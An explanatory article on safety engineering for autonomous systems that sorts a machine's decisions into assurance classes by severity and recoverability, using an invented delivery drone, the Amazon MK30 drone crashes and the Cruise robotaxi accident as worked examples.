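# Assurance classes for autonomous decisions: sorting by consequence and recoverability, and what each class requires of sensing and advice

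## What an assurance class is and why decisions need one

An assurance class is a group of decisions that need the same amount of evidence and protection before a machine may take them on its own. The idea comes from safety engineering, where assurance means gathering evidence that a system deserves trust. How much evidence is enough depends on what could go wrong. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the UK's defence research laboratory, gives transatlantic passenger aircraft as the typical example of systems that need a great deal of evidence. A handful of systems that run for a short time may need less.

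Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call a system autonomous if it makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision or control. The decisions such a system makes vary widely in their consequences. A delivery drone that picks the longer of two safe routes wastes some battery, but it can kill someone if it cuts its motors over a busy street. A developer who demands the same proof for both decisions will ask for too much on the route or too little on the motors. Assurance classes address this by sorting decisions according to how much harm a wrong one can do, whether anyone or anything can undo it in time, and whether a person can step in.

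### The basic terms

Several of the terms come from the US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012). A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an unplanned event that causes death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. Severity is how much harm the mishap could do. Risk combines severity with the mishap's probability.

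A decision is a choice by the system to act or not to act in a given situation, so holding course while another aircraft approaches is a decision. A decision's consequence is the worst credible harm if it is wrong, late, missing or unnecessary. Its recoverability is whether harm from a wrong decision can still be prevented or undone, by what means and in what time.

Two kinds of function support a decision. A sensing function measures or estimates the state of the world or of the system itself, such as how high the drone is or how much charge the battery holds. An advisory function gives a person or another system a warning, recommendation or ranking, but does not itself act.

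Published standards already grade functions by the harm they could do. Aviation uses design assurance levels (DAL), industry at large uses safety integrity levels (SIL), and carmakers use the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). The labels run in different directions (A is the strictest DAL, D the strictest ASIL), but all three schemes require stronger evidence when the possible harm is worse. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) compares the schemes by approximate failure rate, but acknowledges that treating the standards only as failure rates does them a disservice. These assurance levels apply to functions or components, whereas an assurance class applies to a decision.

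### Why software gets no failure probability

To estimate the probability half of risk for a mechanical part such as a bearing, an engineer runs many of them, records when they fail, and calculates a failure rate. The Department of Defense does not accept this method for software. Section 4.4 of its standard describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out historical data as a basis for it. Most software serves one particular application, so there is no population of similar items to count. Lohn quotes a similar warning from DO-178C, the aviation software standard, against quantifying software errors the way engineers quantify random hardware failures.

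This is because hardware and software fail differently. Bearings wear out at different times, but a software error is a design mistake that is in every copy from the day of release and causes a failure whenever the triggering input occurs. In December 2024, Amazon was testing its MK30 delivery drone in Oregon when one drone cut power to its six propellers at 217 feet and fell. Four minutes later a second drone did the same at 183 feet, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg report on the investigation. A software update had made the sensors more prone to false readings. Failure rates from earlier flights could not have accounted for the update, because those flights did not use it.

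Instead of probability, the department uses the degree of control that the software has over the hardware. The scale runs from software that acts with no possibility of safe intervention down to software that has no part in safety. Control and severity together determine the "level of rigor", which is how deeply the developer must analyse and test the software. For the most critical software, the developer must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and then run in-depth safety tests. Safety tests alone are enough for software near the bottom of the scale. If a programme leaves out the work for its most critical software, the missing evidence counts as a high risk even when nobody has found a fault, and the manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk.

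Completing the list of tasks shows that people looked hard for faults, but it doesn't prove that the software rarely fails. The department claims only that the tasks raise confidence and leave fewer faults that could contribute to a hazard. That seems right, and the alternative is a made-up failure rate. Errors in sensing functions are easier to measure than those in most software, because a developer can run a detector on many known cases and count its mistakes. Those counts hold only for conditions like the ones in the test, but they make it reasonable to set numerical error limits for sensing once a decision has its class.

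The standard also gives little detail on specific mitigation strategies for each grade of risk. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a paper from the engineering society SAE, notes this gap and uses the carmakers' standard to help fill it. The 2012 text has since had one revision, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

### Why classify the decision and not the whole system

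Fourastier, Baron and colleagues (2020), in *Assurance levels for decision making in autonomous intelligent systems and their safety*, give a reason to rate severity and control for individual decisions rather than once for the entire machine. An autonomous system decides locally, from information it has collected about its surroundings, using techniques of limited maturity. Its results are only as valid as the assumptions behind them, and some uncertainty is unavoidable. The dependability of the techniques is therefore distinct from the assurance level of the decision-making. A developer might show that a drone's image classifier is excellent and still not know whether its output is good enough for choosing a landing place. Fourastier and colleagues propose building a "trustworthiness module" into the system to supply the assurance that the intended use requires.

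Their argument is conceptual. Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022), in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, tried something similar on real machines, a group of small robots that deliver packages around a university building. They first separated understanding, such as whether there is an object in the path, from deciding what the robot should do about it. They then described each hazardous scenario as a combination of the task, the relevant features of the surroundings, and the option the robot takes.

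Osborne and colleagues consider a robot approaching a blind corner with an object in its path. The robot can carry on at the same speed, slow down, take another route, or stop and wait. For each option, they compare the real situation with the robot's internal model of it. Carrying on at the same speed is hazardous if the corner is there and correct if it isn't. They mark even stopping as potentially unsafe. It is merely inefficient when the corner is real, but a robot that has registered a corner that doesn't exist may stop suddenly for no visible reason. They make the same point about a driverless shuttle that brakes at an empty roundabout and gets hit from behind. Danger can therefore be rated only for a choice in a particular situation, not for an option or a robot in general.

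This way of working also saved effort. The team derived 32 safety requirements, three for the building's management system and the rest for the robots. To check these, they ran a full hazard study of every logical step in the robots' tasks, which came to 834 lines and added no new requirement for the robots. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one robot system in one controllable building, and Osborne and colleagues do not yet argue that it generalises.

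The best-known labels for whole systems are the "levels of autonomy" for cars. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) doubt that such labels are useful and prefer to assess risk directly. A car that shares control with its driver may be more dangerous than a higher-level car that drives itself, because people are poor at supervising automation and at taking over from it. A single label also hides differences in autonomy between a system's functions. A robot may plan its own path while a remote controller sets its goal, as Fisher and colleagues point out.

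Assurance needs to be assigned to decisions, even though existing standards already assign it to functions, which are smaller than whole systems. A function has no particular consequence on its own, because the consequence depends on which decision, if any, uses its output. The same error in an altitude estimate is trivial when the estimate fills in a line of the flight log, and possibly fatal when it triggers the shutdown of the motors.

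A drawback of classifying decisions is that somebody has to find them all. Osborne and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis can miss a critical interaction if the description of the operating environment leaves out a key element. A developer who treats every decision as if it were the machine's most dangerous one avoids that risk. That may well be easier for a simple machine with one dangerous decision, but it is impractical for a machine with dozens of decisions, most of them harmless.

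### How a class passes to the functions behind a decision

A decision's class also determines how much assurance is needed from the functions that feed it. McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as a cycle of four steps: sense, understand, decide, act. For instance, a barometer senses air pressure, and the system calculates its altitude from that pressure, correcting for temperature and weather. Measured and derived values together make up the system's model of the world, on which it bases the decision. They therefore run two safety analyses, each of which produces its own requirements. The first looks for errors in the model that could lead to a hazardous decision, and the second looks for decisions that would be bad even if the model were perfect.

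In practice, the engineer works backwards from a decision, identifying what must be true for it to be right and which function supplies each of those facts. In the blind-corner case, this gave two requirements on understanding. The robot must be aware of blind corners on its path, and it must not detect corners that aren't there. Both requirements matter because a miss and a false alarm lead to different wrong decisions.

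The Department of Defense similarly defines hardware or software as safety-critical if it could contribute to a catastrophic or critical hazard, meaning one that could cause anything from permanent partial disability to death. The definition also covers any safeguard a developer adds to reduce such a hazard.

The Amazon crashes show why this tracing is worth the trouble. Stopping the propellers after landing is a perfectly sensible thing for a drone to do. But the software took its evidence of landing from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and the lidar readings were wrong. The official probable cause, as RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces it, is "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of power. Earlier models had "squat switches", metal prongs that physically confirmed a landing, and Amazon had removed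 them, as Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* recounts from the Bloomberg report. Anyone who starts from the sensor sees a rangefinder and a redundant bit of metal. Starting from the decision, one sees the only two things standing between a flying drone and a motor shutdown. (Accounts differ on what disturbed the lidar. Bloomberg reported rain, but according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the investigators' final report found that there was none in the area that day.)

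A function that feeds several decisions starts with the demands of the strictest one. An advisory function also inherits a demand if a person or another system relies on its output to make the decision, but a camera that only photographs the delivered parcel inherits none. The demand applies to the whole system that supplies a fact, so a single sensor need not meet it alone. As Lohn notes, a system can be more reliable than its parts if the parts are properly independent.

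### The example drone and the order of work

A hypothetical delivery drone serves as the running example. It flies parcels over a town and makes four decisions that matter for safety.

| | Decision | What calls for it | What the drone needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Reroute round bad weather | Storms or strong wind on the planned route | Forecasts and local wind |
| D2 | Turn away from another aircraft | An aircraft on a converging course | Where both aircraft are and how they are moving |
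| D3 | Choose an emergency landing place | A fault that rules out finishing the flight | What and who is on the ground below |
| D4 | Stop the motors and open the parachute | Loss of control in the air | Height, attitude and the state of the motors |

The drone and its figures are invented for illustration, but the decisions are realistic enough. According to FLYING, Amazon's MK30 starts an emergency landing when it meets unexpected weather, obstacles or air traffic, and uses its onboard perception system to look for a clear spot.

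Engineers assess these decisions in a fixed order. They first list the decisions and rate the harm each could do, ignoring any safeguards. They then work out whether a wrong decision can be undone in time, and how far they can count on a human to step in. They combine these ratings into a class, which determines the error limits for sensing, the redundancy and monitoring, the design of any advice to people, and the amount of testing. Once the drone is in service, its operators check whether the class still fits.

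## List the decisions and rate the harm each could do

### Finding the decisions

A decision has to be on the list before its harm can be rated. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, including Osborne and McDermid, 2026) describes a way to draw up that list. The method compares real and believed situations, as the blind-corner study does.

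It begins with an operational domain model, which describes the conditions in which the machine has to be safe. A model for an office robot that lists walls but not their material won't distinguish translucent ones, which lidar may fail to detect. A model for a shuttle bus that drives among pedestrians needs separate entries for children and adults. But each extra detail multiplies the combinations to examine, and Hawkins and colleagues warn that too many make the analysis intractable.

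The engineer next writes the operating scenarios, each covering one task, such as flying a parcel to a garden and returning. The engineer sets where each scenario starts and ends, and writes out the steps in between. At some steps the machine needs information, which the engineer phrases as a yes-or-no question ("Is an aircraft on a converging course?"). Other steps are decisions, where the machine has to choose what to do.

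The engineer then makes a table for each decision. Each row lists the actual situation, the system's estimate of it, one of the options, and the outcome. A simple table for D4 has two situations (the drone is under control or it isn't), two possible estimates, and two options (keep the motors running, or stop them and open the parachute). That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows, of which four are hazardous: two where the drone has lost control and keeps its motors running, and two where it is flying normally and stops them.

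Within each pair, the rows differ only in what the drone believes. If it has lost control without detecting it, the sensing is at fault, but if it has detected the loss and still does nothing, the decision logic is at fault. Hawkins and colleagues include only the task, the state of the surroundings and the decision in the final description of a hazardous scenario. They leave out belief because a false belief is only a possible cause, so D4's four bad rows become two hazardous scenarios. This seems sensible, since a person under a falling drone suffers the same harm either way. The full table is still worth keeping because it shows which requirements belong to sensing and which to the logic.

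These tables grow quickly. With three yes-or-no facts instead of one, there are eight real states, eight possible beliefs and two options, which makes 128 rows. Somebody has to judge which facts matter and may get it wrong. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask for a check on the finished list, for example by an independent reviewer or by simulation. They also suggest comparing the operating scenarios with records from machines already in service.

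### Four ways a decision can fail

For each decision on the list, the engineer asks what happens if it is wrong, late, not made, or made when it isn't needed. The York table has no column for time, so the engineer has to ask about lateness separately.

These failures can differ greatly in the harm they cause. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a driverless car that enters a roundabout in front of a cyclist may kill the cyclist, while one that stops for a cyclist who isn't there risks a rear-end collision, which they consider less severe. Doing nothing can be just as harmful as doing the wrong thing, as when an insulin pump holds its rate steady while the patient's blood sugar climbs.

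For the drone, the four questions give the following answers.

| | Wrong | Late | Missing | Uncalled for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 Reroute | Takes a needlessly long detour | Has to double back | Battles a headwind or turns for home | Takes a detour in good weather |
| D2 Turn away | Turns into the other aircraft's path | Turns too late to miss it | Holds course and collides | Swerves from nothing, perhaps towards real traffic |
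| D3 Choose a landing place | Takes a playground for an empty lot | Loses power before reaching a site | Flies on until it falls | Lands in a street when it could have flown home |
| D4 Stop motors, open parachute | Opens the parachute with the motors still running | Is too low for the parachute to open | Falls at full speed | Comes down wherever the wind takes it |

The rating depends on the worst credible harm in each row. A workable rule is to count a harm as credible if the operating domain allows it. Without such a limit, every row could be rated catastrophic, because any decision can be imagined ending in a death, and the list would be no use for sorting. The drone flies over a town, so it is always credible that somebody is underneath. The surroundings affect severity too. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a robot that bruises an adult could break a small child's bones, and that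 a wet floor could make the impact harder.

### A fallback is also a decision

The decisions a system makes after something has gone wrong are easy to leave off the list. They include fallbacks, the actions a system takes when it can no longer operate normally. A fallback can itself cause harm, as an accident in San Francisco shows.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. Cruise (2024) released the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation of the company's dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent's technical investigation.

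Exponent found that the taxi had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly until they collided. Its predicted paths for the two were consistent with a collision, but the planning software checked only whether either of them would cross the taxi's path and did not account for what would happen if they hit each other. After the Nissan struck the woman, the taxi tracked her only intermittently. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her, the last moment at which a braking command could have prevented contact. The taxi began to brake 0.25 seconds before contact and slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. The decision to brake was late, though Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her as well.

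The taxi's next decision is harder to excuse. Its software could respond to a crash with an emergency stop or with a milder manoeuvre called an "outermost lane stop", which takes the car out of traffic. The choice depended partly on which side of the car was hit, which the software worked out from the last tracked position of the object the car had hit. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used for this had only the woman's raised leg in view, and it pointed towards the neighbouring lane. The software classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over.

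The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. The taxi halted for less than a tenth of a second, then set off again with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. One rear wheel was turning differently from the others, and when the mismatch grew large enough, the software registered a malfunction and ordered an immediate stop. The taxi came to rest 8.8 seconds after it hit her. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time.

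The taxi pulled over because of two less obvious inputs, the side of the impact and the position of a lane edge. Exponent found no evidence of any hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Failure to recognise a pedestrian was not the cause either, because the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a person when it chose its response to a crash. A developer looking for the most safety-critical sensing function might well have picked the pedestrian classifier, improved it at great expense, and still had this accident.

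Pulling over after a crash is usually a good idea, because a car stopped in a live lane may get hit from behind. But if someone is under the car, pulling over can kill them. Applying the four questions to this manoeuvre would have meant considering what happens when the car pulls over and shouldn't. Cruise ranked its fallbacks for malfunctions, from pulling over at the roadside down to a quick stop in the lane. But it ranked them by how much driving ability the car still had, so the ranking could not determine whether it was safe to move.

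A person lying under a car that has just hit them is a plausible scenario, even though it is easy to see in hindsight and no list will contain every freak accident. Cruise's software already graded collisions by the likelihood of injury. In the York method, the scenario should end when the machine is at rest and nobody is in further danger from it. If it ends at the collision, the table will leave out the decision to pull over.

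The woman suffered serious injuries. In its statement on the findings, Cruise acknowledged that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, in part because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. According to Quinn Emanuel, staff had intended to rely on a video to show what had happened, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing all of it.

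### Two severity scales

Each listed decision needs a severity rating, and it makes sense to use an established scale. The Department of Defense has four severity categories. A mishap belongs in the highest one for which it meets any criterion.

| Category | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
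| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The money column adds up repairs, clean-up, the cost of injuries, liabilities and any known fines. It leaves out the loss of an operating permit, which is how Cruise lost its driverless service in California. The dollar limits are conventions, and the 2012 edition raised them. A programme may use its own definitions with formal approval. A small drone company would probably want to, because the table counts a $90,000 loss as negligible. The whole table may also change. According to a presentation from the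 NDIA, a US defence industry association, a joint working group was to recommend whether to revise the standard or replace it with a non-government one.

The environment column and the line between permanent and temporary injury already reflect whether the damage can be undone. An engineer who rates a chemical spill as critical because it is reversible, and then lowers its class for the same reason, has counted reversibility twice.

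Civil aviation uses a different scale. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for airliners and other large aeroplanes, rates a failure by its effect on the aircraft, its crew and other people. Four of its five categories have a limit on how often a failure may occur on average. The fifth, for failures with no effect on safety, has no limit.

| Category | People other than the flight crew | Flight crew | Highest average probability per flight hour |
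|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | Slightly more work | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | Significantly more work, or discomfort | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | Too distressed or overworked to be relied on | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths | Death or incapacitation | 1 in a billion |

Each step up the scale makes the limit a hundred times stricter. In addition, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely that fault is estimated to be. The FAA calls the numbers guidelines and says that meeting them may not be enough to show compliance. For complex systems that depend on software, it also looks for systematic checks on how the developer wrote, implemented and tested the requirements.

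The two scales can rank the same event differently. The Department of Defense rates a failure that kills one passenger as catastrophic, the same as one that kills three hundred. The FAA rates a single passenger death as hazardous, and tolerates such a failure a hundred times as often as one that kills two. The civil rating also depends on who dies. The small-aircraft definitions from the standards body ASTM (2021) count a fatal injury to one member of the flight crew as catastrophic, so a drone that kills the lone pilot of a light aeroplane has caused a catastrophic event on the civil scale too.

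In other cases the civil scale is stricter. By default, the FAA treats anything that prevents continued safe flight and landing as catastrophic. That is reasonable for an aeroplane full of people, but taken literally it would also make a delivery drone's crash into an empty field catastrophic. The Department of Defense would call the same crash negligible if the drone cost less than $100,000 and nobody got hurt. The FAA guidance also barely covers bystanders. Its advice about people on the ground concerns those near an aircraft during ground operations, such as mechanics, not pedestrians under its flight path.

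Both scales are valid, but the civil one assumes a crew and a cabin, while the military one has to cover everything from trucks to munitions. A drone developer is probably better off with the military definitions of harm to people, plus an extra category for several deaths. The developer has to use the same scale for every decision on the list, or the ratings can't be compared.

### Faults copied across a fleet

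After the San Francisco accident, Cruise recalled the software that had decided to pull over. The recall notice, *Cruise Llc* (2023), listed 950 affected units. A later notice, *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), covered 1,194 vehicles that might brake unnecessarily when a car or cyclist came up behind them.

An event that is rare for one aircraft can be common across a large fleet. At one failure per 10 million flight hours, an aircraft flying nonstop would average about 1,140 years before its first failure, but a fleet of 1,140 such aircraft would average about one year. The Department of Defense therefore describes each level of probability twice, once for a single item and once for a fleet. A "remote" event is unlikely but possible in the life of a single item, and can reasonably be expected to happen in a fleet.

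Failures in copied software may also happen close together instead of being spread over the year, because one trigger, such as a faulty map update or the loss of satellite navigation, can reach many machines at once. The two Amazon drones in Oregon fell within minutes of each other. This can raise the severity as well as the frequency. Suppose a software fault could make each drone fall on one person. For a single drone, the fault is hazardous on the civil scale. If the same trigger could bring down several drones in an afternoon, two deaths become credible and the fault is catastrophic. The military scale already puts one death in its top category, but simultaneous failures can still raise the rating for financial loss, since ten losses of $100,000 make one of $1 million. Engineers should therefore rate each decision for one machine, and then for all the machines together that could make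 it at the same time.

### Ratings for the example drone

The illustrative ratings below are for a single drone and exclude the effect of any safeguards. They extend the civil scale to cover people under the flight path.

| | Worst credible harm | Department of Defense | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Delay | Negligible | Minor at most |
| D2 | Deaths aboard another aircraft | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
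| D3 | Death or serious injury on the ground | Catastrophic | Hazardous |
| D4 | Death or serious injury on the ground, from a needless or a missed deployment | Catastrophic | Hazardous |

D1's low rating depends on two assumptions about the operating domain: that the operator launches only when no weather in the area could bring the drone down, and that the drone carries enough charge for the longest detour. If either assumption fails, a bad reroute could end in an emergency landing, and D1 would need the same rating as D3. Somebody will eventually want to fly in worse weather, so the developer should record both assumptions next to the rating.

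D2 is the only decision that endangers people in the air. Its rating is based on the possible harm to the other aircraft, so it would be the same if the drone were cheaper or empty.

D3 and D4 are both fallbacks. The drone needs D3 only after a fault and D4 only after it has lost control, but this rarity doesn't justify a lower rating. How rarely the drone needs a decision doesn't affect how much harm the decision can do, or limit how often it goes wrong. A missed parachute deployment can happen only after a loss of control, but a needless one can happen at any moment of any flight. Making the parachute open more readily reduces missed deployments but increases needless ones.

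## Work out whether a wrong decision can be undone in time

Something can often intervene between a wrong decision and the harm, though a severity rating assumes that nothing does. If the drone picks a bad landing place while it is still high up, an onboard monitor may detect the mistake and send it elsewhere before anyone gets hurt, but nothing on board can help if the drone stops its motors by mistake.

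### Restoring, compensating and preventing

People call a decision reversible when they can restore the earlier state, compensate for the harm, or stop the harm before it happens, although these are very different.

Restoration puts everything back as it was. In *Can You Undo It?*, a study of AI agents that operate software tools, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) say restoration requires that there is a full record of the earlier state, that whoever made the change can write that state back without help, and that no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Even then, restoring can do damage. In their tests, putting back a saved copy of a file erased whatever other people had added since. A machine that moves through the physical world can hardly ever restore anything this fully. The drone can return to its old route, but it can't recover the charge and time it has used.

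Compensation leaves the harm in place and makes up for it, as a refund does for a late parcel. It is adequate for the delay a bad reroute causes, but not for an injury. Waghmare and Sufi warn that an action can do serious harm even when compensation is possible. Compensation should therefore never lower the class of a decision that can hurt people.

A wrong decision by the system that could kill or injure someone counts as recoverable only if some further action can prevent the harm before it happens.

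A reversible action can still cause irreversible harm. An operator can open and close a shutoff valve repeatedly, but closing it after the plant has exploded does not undo the damage. A drone that has landed on a child can take off again, but the child is still hurt. The engineer should therefore ask whether someone or something can stop the harm, not whether the machine can reverse the action. A person's approval does not help either because, as Safin and Balta (2026) point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, whether an action can be undone depends on the action and not on who authorised it.

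### The time budget

Prevention works only if it finishes before the harm occurs. The time budget is the time left over:

time budget = time to harm − (detection time + response time + recovery time)

Time to harm is the time between the wrong decision and the harm if nothing intervenes. Detection time is how long a monitor or person takes to notice the mistake. Response time is how long it takes to choose a recovery and switch to it, and recovery time is how long the recovery takes to remove the danger. The recovery has no margin if detection, response and recovery times add up to the time to harm, and it comes too late if they exceed it.

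Suppose the drone chooses an occupied landing place (D3) and would reach it in 10 seconds. An onboard monitor needs 1 second to detect the mistake, 0.5 seconds to switch control, and 4 seconds to divert the drone.

10 − (1 + 0.5 + 4) = 4.5 seconds

The same sum gives the last moment at which the drone can still recover. The monitor needs 5.5 seconds in total, so if a child runs onto the landing place with 5 seconds to go, the drone cannot get away in time. In effect, the drone makes D3 again at every moment of its descent, and the monitor cannot undo a wrong decision made in the last 5.5 seconds.

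The 10 seconds should be the shortest credible time to harm, and the other figures should be the longest credible times. Averages aren't enough, because the recovery also has to work when conditions are bad. *The Importance of Time*, a guide to timing in safety standards from the chipmaker Analog Devices, notes that engineers add up the maximum guaranteed delays for safety networks and use measurements only to check that the calculation is plausible.

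### Fault tolerant time and process safety time

Carmakers and chemical plants already make similar calculations. *ISO 26262 Part 1* (2018), the vocabulary of the carmakers' safety standard, defines the fault tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The fault must be detected and the car brought to a safe state, or to a temporary emergency mode, within that interval. In these terms, the time budget is what remains of the interval after detection and reaction.

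The interval constrains the design of the whole car. Spreading a function over many components adds delay, according to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), while moving it to one central computer saves time but creates a single point of failure. The switch to a fallback also has to fit within the interval. In the automated driving system that *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) examines, the fallback needs only ASIL B, because slowing down limits the risk, but the logic that switches to it needs ASIL D, the strictest level. This makes sense, because a fallback is useless if the car switches to it too late or at the wrong moment.

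The process industry's equivalent is process safety time, which runs from a failure in the process or its controls to the hazardous event. Ed Marszal, who sits on the committee for the industry's standard IEC 61511, criticised the term in the Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast in January 2025. He described a chemical reactor whose cooling pump fails. Coolant keeps flowing for a while, then heat builds up, and the temperature later passes the trip point, at which the safety system should act. The metal sleeve around the thermometer also has to warm up. Process safety time includes this whole delay, and minutes may pass before the safety system can detect the problem. The committee therefore planned to specify a "maximum equipment response time", which starts only when the sensor can register the problem.

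| Measure | Starts with | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | The wrong decision | The harm |
| Fault tolerant time interval | A fault | The earliest possible hazardous event |
| Process safety time | A failure in the process or its controls | The hazardous event |
| Maximum equipment response time | The sensor being able to register the trip condition | The hazardous event |

The starting points matter most for autonomous systems, because a decision can be wrong even when everything works as designed. Both established measures start when something breaks. Investigators found no contributing fault in the San Francisco taxi, so neither measure would have had an obvious starting point. Starting from the wrong decision avoids this problem, but it also means that detection time has to include Marszal's dead time. If a tree hides the people on the landing place for the first 3 seconds of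 the descent, those 3 seconds count as detection time, however fast the camera is.

The endpoints differ too. In the car standard, a hazardous event is a hazard combined with a situation in which it could cause harm, so it can come before any injury. A failed brake, for example, may have no effect until the driver needs it. Measuring to the hazardous event rather than to the injury is more cautious, and it is sensible when nobody can say exactly when the injury would follow.

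To estimate the time available, Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, divide the distance to the danger point by the speed of approach:

time available = (value at the danger point − value at the alarm) ÷ rate of change

In one of their cases, an alarm sounds when a compressor's discharge reaches 80°C, and the design limit is 120°C. If the temperature rose by 10°C a minute, it would reach the limit 4 minutes after the alarm. They use the design limit because nobody knows exactly where the equipment would fail, and they check the answer in a simulation because the rate seldom stays constant. The simulated times for their plant were far below the 20 to 30 minutes that industry guidance recommends for an operator's response to a safety alarm. For the drone's landing, the equivalent calculation is height divided by rate of descent.

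Sources disagree about how much time should be left over. A common rule of thumb is that a safety function should respond in less than half the time available. Marszal rejects the rule and requires only that the whole function respond within the time available. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, treats the margin as an allowance for equipment that slows down with age, as valves stick and sensors get dirty. He calculates that the rule allows for a slowdown of about 7% a year, compounded over ten years, which is too much for some equipment and possibly too little for others.

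D3 fails the rule of thumb because the monitor and the diversion take 5.5 of the 10 seconds. Dearden's approach is more informative here. The electronics are unlikely to slow down much, but a worn battery or a strong headwind could lengthen the diversion. The diversion takes 4 seconds and would still finish in time if it took just under 8.5, so the developer can test whether it ever takes longer than that.

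### Recoverable states

The time budget describes one mistake and one recovery. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, and reinforcement learning, which trains software through rewards, ask the same question about every situation a machine can get into. A state is a description of the machine and its surroundings at one moment, such as position, speed and charge. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A state *s* is recoverable if there is some policy π for which

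P(the system reaches the safe set within time *T*, without entering an unsafe state first | start in *s*, follow π) ≥ δ

The safe set is the set of states the machine must return to, *T* is the time limit, and δ is the required probability of success, such as 99.9%.

Suppose a car is heading for a wall 10 metres away, needs 30 metres to stop and has no room to swerve. It has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid a crash. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) classes such states as irrecoverable, separate from safe and unsafe ones. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, therefore define the safe set as the states from which a car's normal driving policy would avoid unsafe states for ever. A recoverable state lies outside that set, but some other policy can still bring the car back into it.

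A monitor that can hand control to a simpler backup has to check that the backup could keep the machine safe from the next state onward. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a monitor can fail if it checks only that the next state itself is safe, because the backup may be unable to save the machine from there. The stricter check can greatly restrict the main controller, and in one example it never lets that controller act.

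Setting the time limit also involves a trade-off. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) points out that a long limit lets a vehicle stay at a higher risk for longer, while a very short one may require harder braking than the vehicle can achieve.

The probability comes from *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012). Moldovan and Abbeel wanted robots to learn by trial and error without getting stuck or breaking. They call a robot's exploration safe if the robot, when recalled at an unpredictable moment, can return home with probability at least δ. They also show why the robot needs a return policy it can identify. If two maps are equally likely and each has a different route home, a way home certainly exists, but the robot doesn't know which route to take, and the wrong one may be fatal. Similarly,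 an empty car park behind the drone is no help to D3 if the drone has never seen it.

### What proofs and learned estimates can establish

Reachability analysis uses a model of how the machine moves to work out which states it can get to from where. Guan and Li's version works backwards from the safe set. Every state in the safe set scores 1 and every unsafe state scores 0. Any other state scores β, a number between 0 and 1, times the best score that a single action can reach:

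G(s) = β × max over actions *a* of G(f(s, a))

Here f(s, a) is the state that follows when the machine takes action *a* in state *s*. With β = 0.9, a state one step from safety scores 0.9 and a state two steps away scores 0.81. A state with no safe way back scores 0. Repeating the calculation until the scores stop changing gives the full set of recoverable states and the quickest way back from each.

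The proof applies only to the model. Guan and Li assume that each action has exactly one outcome, so a gust of wind has to be modelled as a sudden jump to another state. Their guarantee covers only jumps that land in the safe or recoverable set. The proof also does not establish that the machine has identified its current state correctly, and an error there is often the original fault.

Exact answers are also hard to calculate. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* notes that identifying every irrecoverable state can require perfect knowledge of the machine's behaviour arbitrarily far ahead. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that when that behaviour is uncertain, even deciding whether a sufficiently safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method for the general case is known. They instead use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It rules out some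 safe policies, but it never passes an unsafe one if the assumptions about the robot's surroundings are right.

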